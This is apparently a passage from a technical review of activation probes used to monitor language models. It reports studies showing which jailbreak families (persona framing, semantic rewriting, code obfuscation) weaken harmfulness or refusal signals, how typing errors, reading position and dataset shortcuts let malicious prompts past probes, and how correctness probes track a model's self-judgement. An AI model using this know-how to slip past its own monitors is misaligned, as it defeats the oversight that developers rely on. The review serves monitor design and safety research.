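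The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Adding it to a harmless request usually left the answer at "No", which Zhao and colleagues took to mean that the model's judgement had not changed. But "No" is also a common way to refuse, and adding the direction to a harmful request also produced "No". The direction may just make "No" more likely, whatever the model's judgement is. When a reader raised a similar question, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may elicit words of refusal rather than a real decision to decline.

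On jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal fell overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. This supports the second account for those prompts, while the first may still explain the rest. Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged, so a model can stop refusing harmful requests while still representing them as harmful. However, the harmfulness direction varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did, so a probe trained on one kind of harm may miss another even when the harmfulness signal remains.

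### Three attack families with three patterns

Chua and colleagues compared the accounts by measuring both signals on three families of attack. Persona framing gives the model a character to play, semantic rewriting rephrases the request to seem innocuous, and code obfuscation presents it as a programming task. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They measured successful jailbreaks in Llama at layer 27, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. The two directions are much more closely aligned around layer 12, so measurements there would distinguish the accounts less well.

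They also looked for the signals in the model's answers. For this they computed new directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of an answer:

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

The three means come from harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. In Llama, the three families gave these patterns:

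| Attack family | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | High | Suppressed | Both high |
| Semantic rewriting | Lower than for harmless requests | High | Both high |
| Code obfuscation | About as low as for harmless requests | About as low as for harmless requests | Weak |

Code obfuscation fits the first account, at least until the model begins to answer, and persona framing fits the second. Semantic rewriting fits neither well, because the model complied despite a high refusal signal. Chua and colleagues do not explain why it complied.

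Measurements by He and colleagues suggest an explanation. In Llama-2-7b, they identified one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) that promotes refusal and another that promotes affirmative answers. Under the same rewriting attack, the refusal head was as active as on plain harmful requests, but the affirmative head's activity rose from about −0.02 to 0.98 of its level on safe requests. The model may have had equally strong signals to refuse and to comply. Their last-token probes may have been detecting refusal, which would also explain why the probes classified the attack as harmful even though Chua and colleagues found its harmfulness signal to be low.

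For persona framing and rewriting, both signals were strong again once the model was answering, but too late to affect what it did. Chua and colleagues plotted each group of prompts at the token where its signal peaked, and the position of that token isn't known in advance when a monitor is running. A probe that takes the maximum over tokens would best match this measurement, while one that averages over the whole answer might get a weaker signal.

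The result for code obfuscation is less certain. In their main analysis, Chua and colleagues place the answers to this attack apart from harmless ones, in a region of weaker activation. Later they say that both the prompts and the answers cluster with harmless text. A monitoring probe could still work with a weak signal, but not if the signal is missing.

The patterns were also less clear in Qwen. Code obfuscation again resembled harmless requests. For semantic rewriting, one passage in the paper reports moderate to high values on both directions, but another reports a negative harmfulness value in both models. If the first passage is right, a harmfulness probe on Qwen should catch many rewritten requests that the same kind of probe on Llama would miss. Chua and colleagues found related directions in Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, but measured the attacks only on Llama and Qwen.

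### Why a low signal does not establish the cause

A difference of means captures everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. Chua and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench, which contains short harmful instructions, and their harmless ones from UltraChat, which contains general conversations. These sets also differ in style and subject, so the "harmfulness" direction may partly reflect wording. Chua and colleagues attribute the negative value for rewritten requests to their resemblance to educational text. If so, the attack may have changed the style of the request without removing the information that it is dangerous.

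That information could also be present in another direction or in a non-linear pattern. A probe using $v$ will miss a request with a low value along $v$, but a probe trained on examples of the attack might still detect it. Chua and colleagues plotted only successful jailbreaks, so their plots can't show whether failed attempts from the same family look different.

Their training experiment tests HARC, a fine-tuning method that trains a model to produce the harmfulness and refusal signals together, so that either one leads to a refusal. In Llama, HARC cut the harm score for semantic rewriting from 0.47 to 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score for code obfuscation only from 0.35 to 0.29. Ordinary refusal training on the same data cut the rewriting score to 0.05, so that improvement doesn't depend on linking the two signals. This makes the difference between the two attacks weaker evidence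 that code obfuscation leaves little signal to amplify.

A more specific check compares training on the prompt signals alone with training on the answer signals alone. If the harm in code-obfuscated requests becomes detectable only during the answer, training on the answer signals should work better. It did in Llama, with a score of 0.22 against 0.27, but it worked worse in Qwen, with 0.33 against 0.27.

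Kumar and Ahuja test what makes each individual jailbreak succeed. They start with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. Their method, LOCA, patches the jailbreak's activations with those of the refused request, one token and one direction at a time, until the model's first output token matches that of the original refusal. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into interpretable features. In Llama-3.1-8B, about six changes were enough on average, whereas two earlier methods usually hadn't succeeded even after 20.

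In one case they examined closely, a persona-style jailbreak had obtained instructions for acquiring firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature active on harmless requests for code. The jailbreak therefore seems to have at least partly disguised the harm, although Chua and colleagues found that persona framing leaves the harmfulness signal intact. The two results may be compatible, because the first change was to a template token and Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness at the end of the user's message.

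The case suggests that attacks within one family can work differently, and Chua and colleagues tested only one method from each family. LOCA also has limits, because a change that restores refusal isn't necessarily the reverse of what the jailbreak did, and a model whose first word matches a refusal may still comply. Kumar and Ahuja also found some changes they couldn't interpret, including one that restored refusal by strengthening a feature associated with harmless questions.

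### Which probes should fail with the model

If the patterns in Llama hold, the number of shared failures should depend on the attack family and on what the probe learned to detect. Suppose a linear probe gives weight $\alpha$ to the harmfulness direction and $\beta$ to the refusal direction. If the directions are perpendicular and a prompt has values $h$ and $r$ along them, the probe's score is

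$$w^\top x = \alpha h + \beta r$$

In reality the two signals are clearest at different tokens, so this is a simplification. The values of $h$ and $r$ below are invented, but they follow the pattern that Chua and colleagues found in Llama:

| Prompt | $h$ | $r$ | Harmfulness probe ($\alpha=1, \beta=0$) | Refusal probe ($\alpha=0, \beta=1$) | Mixed probe ($\alpha=\beta=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
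| Plain harmful request | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persona framing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Semantic rewriting | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Code obfuscation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.6, all three probes separate plain harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly. On the jailbreaks, the harmfulness probe catches only persona framing, the refusal probe catches only semantic rewriting, and the mixed probe catches none of them. A developer who trained a probe on harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers could end up with any of the three, because $h$ and $r$ always agree in that data. Adding harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses would push the probe towards tracking harmfulness.

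A refusal probe that reads the prompt should usually have the highest coincident-failure ratio, since a weak refusal signal is often the reason the model complied. The ratio for a harmfulness probe should be low if most successful attacks use persona framing and high if most use code obfuscation.

A probe on the answer should catch more of the persona-framed and rewritten requests, whichever of the two signals it detects. But the model has already begun to write something harmful by the time the probe catches it, so the service has to hold back the text or cut it off. Code obfuscation is the type of jailbreak most likely to get past probes on both the prompt and the answer.

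## How fixed probes perform on jailbreaks and ordinary typing errors

Patterns in a model's activations suggest which jailbreaks a probe will miss, but they don't give a miss rate. To measure that rate, researchers train a probe, fix its weights and run it on inputs not designed to fool it. If a second probe on the same model's activations catches an input that the first one missed, the miss was due to the first probe, not the model.

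### Recall on jailbreaks that worked

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) trained probes for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary conversations and harmful requests that contained no jailbreaks, then tested them on seven types of jailbreak. They kept only the attempts that fooled the model, so the share of these that a probe missed is $P(D \mid M)$. For the median type, linear probes and small neural networks caught over 90% at a false positive rate of 1%. Averaged over the seven types, a linear probe missed 16% when it read the last token of the prompt and 5% when it read the answer.

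The gap in recall between prompt and answer was widest for requests that another language model had rewritten, often as creative writing. Recall on those was 64% from the prompt and 95% from the answer. This fits Chua and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness signal for rewritten requests was low until the model began to answer.

Probes that used only a difference of means caught 40% of jailbreaks on average from the last prompt token, against 84% for linear probes trained by logistic regression on the same activations. On one type of jailbreak they caught none, while the trained linear probe caught all of them, so the activations contained information that the difference-of-means probe missed. This suggests that studies which track a difference-of-means direction understate what a trained probe can detect. Bailey and colleagues discarded the failed attempts, so a coincident-failure ratio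 can't be calculated from their data.

Bailey and colleagues found a different pattern in models that developers had hardened by training their internal representations. One hardening method, circuit breakers, trains a model to scramble its own activations on harmful inputs, and another trains it to withstand disturbances to its activations. On these models, attacks aimed only at the model also evaded many of the probes, often reducing their recall to 0%. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the hardening acts as a built-in harm detector, so inputs that evade it tend to evade an added probe too. Knight and Leveson suspected that testing has a similar effect on software. However, the attacks required access to the model's weights. On the circuit-breaker model, the probes that read the answer still caught most of them.

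### The same requests inside jailbreak templates

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes on the same harmful requests in plain form and inside jailbreak templates, to isolate the effect of the jailbreak. The probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts, and they read only the last token of the prompt. Doda also tested them on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

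| Model | Plain requests missed | Same requests in templates missed | XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 5.0% | 36.4% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would recover some of the missed jailbreaks, but the probes already flag a quarter to a third of the harmless XSTest prompts. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system in which a second safeguard runs only if the probe flags a prompt, so the second safeguard cannot catch jailbreaks that the probe misses.

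A larger probe did not solve the problem. These probes first multiply the activation vector by a matrix $W$ with 64 rows, so they respond only to the part of the vector in the 64 dimensions those rows span. When Doda increased the number of rows to 1,024, recall on the templates rose from 72% to 78% in Llama but fell from 64% to 56% in OLMo3.

Doda then measured how much of a direction $d$ the probe can respond to at all:

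$$E_W(d) = \frac{\lVert \Pi_W d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2}$$

Here $\Pi_W$ projects a vector onto the dimensions that $W$ covers. The share was between 9% and 13% for the direction from harmless to plain harmful prompts, and between 2.4% and 3.5% for the direction from harmless prompts to missed jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a random direction would average 64/4,096, or 1.6%. The missed jailbreaks differ from harmless prompts, but mostly along directions that training on plain requests would not teach the probe to use.

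Some of the evidence of harm also appears earlier in the prompt. Doda could locate the original request inside 87 of the 250 jailbreaks that the Llama probe missed. In all 87, the probe's score exceeded the threshold somewhere within the request. The score peaked at 0.998 on average and fell to an average of 0.174 by the last token. However, a high score partway through a prompt means little, because using the highest score over all tokens flagged every XSTest prompt as well as every jailbreak.

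A model of the whole sequence gives better evidence. Doda compressed each token's activations to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe how a sequence moves between a few unobserved states. One learned from plain harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. If the first model gives the sequence $z$ of a prompt with $T$ tokens the likelihood $P_1(z)$, and the second gives it $P_2(z)$, the prompt's score is

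$$s = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{P_1(z)}{P_2(z)}$$

This method caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the probe had missed in Llama, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo3. It also flagged fewer XSTest prompts, between 6% and 15%. So the models' activations seem to have contained usable evidence of harm for most of the missed requests. But Doda did not test harmless requests inside the same templates, so the method may partly be responding to the templates. Doda also did not record whether the models complied, so some of the misses may be requests that the models would have refused anyway.

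### Harmful intent and successful attacks

A probe can be good at detecting harmful requests and still miss the ones that matter most. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in plain form and inside a jailbreak. Their monitor, Active Attention Probing, uses attention weights, which determine how much information a model draws from each earlier token. It inserts a short learned sequence of vectors before the user's message and measures how strongly the prompt's final token draws on it. The sequence stays in the same place whatever the user writes, so measurements from plain and jailbroken versions of a request are comparable. A classifier converts these measurements into a score for harmful intent. The monitor is self-derived, although its input is attention weights instead of activations.

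The jailbreaks raised the number of harmful answers from 5 to 27 out of 100, while the AUROC for harmful intent fell from 0.936 to 0.803. Luo and colleagues then compared the 27 jailbreaks that worked with the 73 that failed. A randomly chosen success scored above a randomly chosen failure only 22% of the time, so the monitor tended to rate the successful attacks as less harmful.

Their counts are enough to calculate the coincident-failure ratio at two thresholds:

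| False positive rate | Successful attacks missed | Failed attacks missed | Coincident-failure ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 23 of 27 | 42 of 73 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 11.1% | 19 of 27 | 14 of 73 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

At the lower false positive rate, the monitor missed 65 of the 100 attacks, including 23 that succeeded against the model. If its misses were independent of the model's failures, it would have missed about 18 of the successful attacks. At the higher false positive rate, it missed 19 successful attacks, compared with 9 expected under independence. The higher-rate setting stopped many more attacks, but most of the additional attacks it stopped would have failed anyway.

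A likely reason is that the model refuses requests that strongly resemble harmful ones, so the attacks that succeed have a weaker signal. The ranking was also reversed for plain requests, although only five of those succeeded. Differences between the underlying requests don't fully explain the reversal, because the relationship persisted after Luo and colleagues adjusted for the type of jailbreak and the score of each request's plain version. Four other internal signals, including one based on the model's tendency to refuse, showed the same reversal.

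Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, barely separated successful attacks from failed ones (AUROC 0.507). On 350 jailbreaks from another collection, it scored 0.625 and the internal monitor scored 0.359. This is some evidence that the internal monitor's ranking is reversed because it shares the model's computation. However, Llama Guard was also used to label which answers were harmful, which may have favoured it. A second judge, based on Qwen3, counted 14 successes instead of 27, but the internal monitor's AUROC was again 0.220.

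The same split appears in detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the model is processing, such as a web page. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports that PIShield, which uses a model's internal features to recognise attacks, had an AUROC of 0.898 on failed attacks against a Qwen model but 0.637 on successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts to the untrusted text, gave higher scores to the successful attacks and detected them with an AUROC of 0.949. This shows that a self-derived monitor does not always do worse when the model fails. Attention Tracker seems to do better because it measures part of the process by which an injection takes control.

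### Training a probe on success

A developer could avoid the mismatch by training a probe to predict whether an attack will succeed. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tried this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They ran the attempts on five open models and trained probes on the last prompt token, using equal numbers of successes and failures. When tested on the same attack methods they were trained on, the probes were over 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

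Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attack methods, and for each one trained probes on the other nine and tested them on the one left out. Average accuracy on the unseen method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. A probe that scores below 50% has learned a pattern that accompanies successful attacks with the known methods but failed attacks with the new one. Probes carried over better on Ministral-8B, an exception among the models tested, which had little safety training.

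Luo and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They trained a classifier on outcomes, using the same internal measurements as before. It ranked successes above failures with an AUROC of 0.930, and 0.875 on a type of jailbreak absent from its training data. But their jailbreaks were all templates around one set of requests, and they differed less from one another than the methods Kirch and colleagues tested. On the separate collection of 350 jailbreaks, the AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only word frequencies.

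These studies indicate that a model's internal representation of a prompt often contains information about whether an attack will work. A probe trained on plain harmful requests doesn't use that information, and one trained on known attacks may use it in a way that fails on new attacks.

### Typing errors that affect the probe more than the model

A probe can also miss an input that the model handles correctly. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) introduced single typing errors into prompts for three models. An error rotated the activation vector at the mistyped token by 43 to 56 degrees on average and left its length almost unchanged. For comparison, the vectors that a probe reads from two unrelated prompts to Llama-3.1-8B differ by about 35 degrees.

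The disturbance fades quickly. Ten tokens later it had fallen below 15% of its original size. For a vector of length $R$ that rotates by an angle $\theta$, the largest possible change in a linear probe's score is

$$|\Delta \text{score}| \le \lVert w \rVert \cdot 2R\sin(\theta/2)$$

Rotating the activation vector at the token the probe reads by 50 degrees can change the probe's score by up to $0.85R\lVert w \rVert$. In Llama, a typing error ten tokens earlier rotated that vector by only 4.7 degrees, which can change the score by up to $0.08R\lVert w \rVert$, about a tenth as much.

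David and colleagues then added about three small errors to each message, mostly near the end, and ran a linear probe that reads the last token of the user's message. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe's recall on malicious prompts fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it missed more than five times as many. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer who monitored AUROC alone would hardly notice. A language-model judge found that the models' answers stayed substantially the same in 82% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Most of the additional misses should therefore not be shared failures, because the model still refuses what it refused before.

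The damage depended on which tokens the probe used. This table gives the change in recall, in percentage points, for five probes on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Probe | A few errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, mean of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Neural network, mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
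| Maximum, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points on the messages with a few errors, about as much as the linear probe, so the weakness comes from reading only that token, not from the type of classifier. When every second word contained an error, the models' answers changed much more often than with only a few, and some refusals turned into compliance. With that many errors, the model and the probe can fail together without any deliberate attack.

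David and colleagues propose fixing this by moving the position at which the probe is read. After the user's message, the system temporarily appends a fixed text of about 30 tokens, reads the probe at the end of it, and then discards the text so that it doesn't affect the model's answer. This adds little computation because the model can reuse what it has already computed for the message. The effect of a typing error has mostly faded by the end of the added text. With a probe retrained for this position, recall was 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on those with errors. Retraining the original probe on messages with errors helped less, leaving recall at 93.8%.

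The wording of the added text also matters. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compared several versions on types of data absent from the probe's training. Telling the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised AUROC by 3.8 points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 0.6 in Qwen, where there was little room to improve. Asking it to classify the message into meaningless categories A and B worked almost as well, while a neutral request to read carefully did little. With an instruction to classify, the activations come from a model that is partway into classifying the request, which makes the probe more like a separate run of the same model. David and Fomin measured detection but not compliance, so it is unknown whether the instruction also reduces shared failures.

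### What a probe learns from its data

Typing errors reduce a probe's performance less than a change of data set does. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts. With examples from every collection in both training and test data, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole collection at a time for testing, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. The loss is much larger at a false positive rate of 1%. David and colleagues found that their last-token probe caught only 39% of malicious prompts from unseen collections, even without typing errors. Their added text raised that to 47%.

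Many of these collections are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can do well in training by recognising the collection. Fomin measured this by looking at how each feature's weight changes when one collection is missing:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with all the data, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without collection $i$. A feature whose weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one collection is removed has an $r_j$ of 0.125, which suggests that it mainly identified that collection. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts of this kind. According to David and Fomin, however, the shortcuts do not causally explain the drop in performance, so its cause remains partly unknown. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a related problem in an early-layer probe on Vicuna. The probe separated two harmless collections from each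 other (AUROC 0.866) better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643), so it had largely learned to detect topics.

A probe meant to predict what a model is about to do can fail in a similar way. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B by giving the model the beginning of an unsafe answer and training the probes to predict how it would continue. The activations identified the subject of the prompt almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but the best probe for the model's future behaviour reached only 0.801. It was 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject and tested on another gave no improvement in five of six combinations.

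A Qwen coding model gave a similar result. One direction separated a fine-tuned version from the original with an AUROC of 1.000, but it flagged none of the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe answer. A perfect score on the contrast that defined the direction is therefore weak evidence that it will detect the behaviour.

### Which failures come from the model

Most of these misses seem to come from the probe. A few typing errors near the end of a message cause misses mainly because the probe reads at a poor position. A probe that reads the same model a few tokens later recovers almost all of the loss. Reading position and training data probably both explain the jailbreaks that Doda's probes missed, since a method with the same training data caught most of them by using the whole prompt. Poor results on unseen collections suggest a problem with the training data, although nobody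 has shown that a better-trained probe would recover all of that loss.

The failures most likely to come from the model are those on encoded requests and on attacks against hardened models. When Luo and colleagues encoded both harmful and harmless requests in base64 or a simple cipher, their monitor's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, and it was no better on four other models. A model that can't decode the text can't represent the harm in it, but it also can't give a harmful answer. A model that decodes the request only while answering is the dangerous case, and a probe on the answer has a better chance of detecting the harm. An AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove that the information is missing, because a different classifier may find it in the same measurements. On other unfamiliar data, Luo and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.55 from logistic regression and 0.75 from a classifier built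 from decision trees.

A monitor trained on harmful intent tends to miss successful attacks in particular, partly because of the model's computation and partly because of the monitor's training data. The computation probably makes the signal weak on the same attacks that get past the model's refusal training, so the monitor ranks them low. But the outcome-trained classifier ranked most of these attacks correctly using the same measurements, so better training data could remove much of the overlap between the monitor's failures and the model's for known attacks. Kirch and colleagues' results suggest that this improvement often won't extend to a new attack method.

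## Whether probes repeat the model's own mistakes

Language models also make mistakes without being attacked. A model may get a politician's birth date wrong or drop a minus sign in an answer that reads as fluently as a correct one. Developers can train a probe on right and wrong answers to flag those that are probably wrong. The model and the probe fail together when the model gives a wrong answer and the probe scores it as right.

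The main worry is that a probe trained to detect whether a model's answers are correct may instead detect whether the model would judge them correct, because the two often match. Such a probe would miss the mistakes the model is most confident about, and a developer could learn roughly as much by asking the model whether its answers were right.

### Where correctness and self-judgement disagree

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tested this on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models solved maths problems and named the actors who played particular film characters. In a separate turn, Lu asked each model whether it believed its answer was correct, and took the reply as the model's self-judgement. In one example, a model calculated 14 × 14 as 197 instead of 196, then gave "Yes" a probability of 0.86 when asked whether 197 was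 correct.

Crossing correctness with self-judgement gives four cells:

| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | A | B |
| **Answer is wrong** | C (such as 197) | D |

Only the conflict cells, B and C, can show whether a probe detects correctness or self-judgement. The two agree in cells A and D, so either kind of probe would score A above D. A probe that detects correctness should score a right answer that the model rejects above 197, a wrong answer that it accepts. A probe that detects self-judgement should score 197 higher.

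Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before the model received the question about it, so the probe can't simply be detecting the word "Yes" or "No".

### Splitting the usual direction in two

A developer who contrasts clear successes with clear failures gets the direction from the mean activations of cell D to those of cell A. Lu shows that it is the sum of two parts:

$$W_{\text{mix}} = \mu_A - \mu_D = W_{\text{self}} + W_{\text{corr}}$$

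$$W_{\text{self}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\mu_C - \mu_D)\right], \qquad W_{\text{corr}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\right]$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the mean activation vector of the answers in cell A, and likewise for the other cells. The self-judgement part compares endorsed with rejected answers of the same correctness. The correctness part compares right with wrong answers that have the same self-judgement.

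Suppose each activation vector had only two numbers. The first is 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the second is 2 for endorsed answers and −2 for rejected ones. Then $W_{\text{corr}}$ is (2, 0), $W_{\text{self}}$ is (0, 4) and $W_{\text{mix}}$ is (2, 4), which gives these scores:

| Answer | Activations | Correctness part | Self-judgement part | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
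| Right, endorsed | (1, 2) | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Right, rejected | (1, −2) | 2 | −8 | −6 |
| Wrong, endorsed (197) | (−1, 2) | −2 | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong, rejected | (−1, −2) | −2 | −8 | −10 |

A higher score means the answer looks more correct, so the probe raises an alarm when the score is low. With the usual direction, 197 scores 6, and a right answer that the model rejects scores −6.

An ordinary test would hardly reveal the problem. If the model endorses 90% of its right answers and rejects 90% of its wrong ones, the usual direction has an AUROC of 0.99, because it misranks only the 1% of pairs that match a rejected right answer with an endorsed wrong one. Yet at a threshold of 0, the probe misses every wrong answer that the model endorses. A threshold of 8 would catch them without flagging the endorsed right answers, which score 10. How well a real probe detects endorsed wrong answers therefore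 depends on how far their scores are from those of endorsed right answers.

### What transferred between subjects

Lu sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions that a model got right in some samples and wrong in others. For each of these questions, Lu picked one right and one wrong answer and kept the pair only if the model was at least 70% confident in both of its verdicts. This left between 249 and 2,146 conflict answers for each combination of model and subject.

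In the simplest test, Lu fitted a direction without self-judgement labels, by subtracting the mean activations of wrong answers from those of right answers in one subject, and then applied it to the conflict answers in the other. The first column below gives the chance that this direction scored a wrong but endorsed answer above a right but rejected one, which should be below 0.5 for a probe for correctness. The other two columns show how well each part of the split direction ranked what it was supposed to detect, so both should be above 0.5.

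| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Correctness labels alone | Self-judgement part | Correctness part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
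| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The direction fitted on correctness alone followed self-judgement in all eight tests. The self-judgement part transferred every time, and the correctness part never did. The pattern also held on two multiple-choice tests that Lu had not used for fitting, and neither the length nor the probability of the answers explained it. These results show that a probe can transfer between tasks because it detects self-judgement, although researchers have often taken such transfer as a sign that a probe detects truth in general.

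The correctness part did worse than guessing, which a lack of information alone would not explain. One possible reason is that the split treats self-judgement as yes or no, although it comes in degrees. If a model has higher confidence in the right answers it endorses than in the wrong ones it endorses, comparing the two still picks up self-judgement.

Testing within one subject helped little. The correctness part scored below 0.5 in seven of eight cases and 0.693 in the eighth, Llama on maths. That case shows a correctness signal can exist, but the same part scored 0.222 when Lu fitted it on maths and tested it on films.

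The conflict cells are a severe test for a monitor. A service mostly needs to distinguish wrong answers that the model endorses, such as 197, from right answers that it also endorses. Lu's regression on all four cells can be used to estimate that difference. Among endorsed answers to the same question, the correctness part scored right answers above wrong ones in every transfer, but only by 0.03 to 0.53 standard deviations. The model's endorsement moved the score by 0.69 to 1.37 standard deviations. The score therefore contains some information about correctness, but the model's judgement of its own answers affects it more strongly.

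Lu selected questions with mixed results and confident verdicts, so the study doesn't show how often a probe would miss errors in ordinary use. Even in this sample, the share of wrong answers that the model endorsed ranged from 9% for Qwen2.5-14B on films to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B on maths. Lu also tested only linear directions computed from means. Bailey and colleagues found that trained linear probes caught far more jailbreaks than difference-of-means probes did, so a trained probe might find a correctness signal that Lu's directions missed.

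### False answers that come from recall

A model might endorse a false answer because it produced that answer in the same way as a true one. "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training text. This association helps a model state correctly that Obama studied in Chicago, but it can also lead the model to say he was born there. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether probes can detect such errors.

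The researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the final token and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning that the model had relied on something it had learned about the person. They classed the rest as unassociated, which are closer to guesses, such as a plausible city for someone the model has hardly encountered.

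They then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from right answers. The results for Llama, as AUROC, were:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

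Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the person, not whether the result is true. The attention probe is weaker evidence because the researchers had already used attention to sort the errors. The probes on the name and the last token show the same gap without that direct overlap.

At a middle threshold, a probe caught 87% of unassociated errors and flagged about 8% of right answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and flagged 32% of right answers. A lack of suitable training examples doesn't explain this gap, because each probe for associated errors learned from 1,000 of them. By contrast, another classifier on the same model's activations could detect many of the jailbreaks that fixed probes missed.

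Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% for the people with the most Wikipedia views and about 1% for those with the fewest. If users mostly ask about well-known people, a probe will miss more of the model's errors than a test on a random list of names would suggest. The probe still did better on associated errors than the probability of the answer, which was no better than guessing.

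### Right answers that the output leaves out

In other cases, activations contain information that the model's answer does not reflect. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each of a set of trivia questions and used a probe to choose the answer most likely to be right. One question asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, but the probe chose Blaenavon, the correct answer.

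On questions where Mistral usually gave the same wrong answer but produced the right one at least once, its standard answer was right 11% of the time and the probe's choice 53%. A majority vote would have been wrong on all of them. On maths questions of the same kind, the probe raised accuracy from 10% to 82%. Across all the trivia questions the gain was smaller, from 63% to 71%, partly because the probe can't choose a right answer that the model never produces.

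This doesn't contradict Lu's finding. How often a model gives an answer is different from whether it endorses that answer when asked, and Mistral might have endorsed Blaenavon. Choosing among answers to one question is also easier than deciding whether a single answer is wrong, because the probe only has to score one answer above the others. But Orgad and colleagues also tested whether their probe could detect errors in single answers, and it had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia. Asking Mistral whether its answer was true gave at most 0.74, so the probe had learned more than the model's stated verdict.

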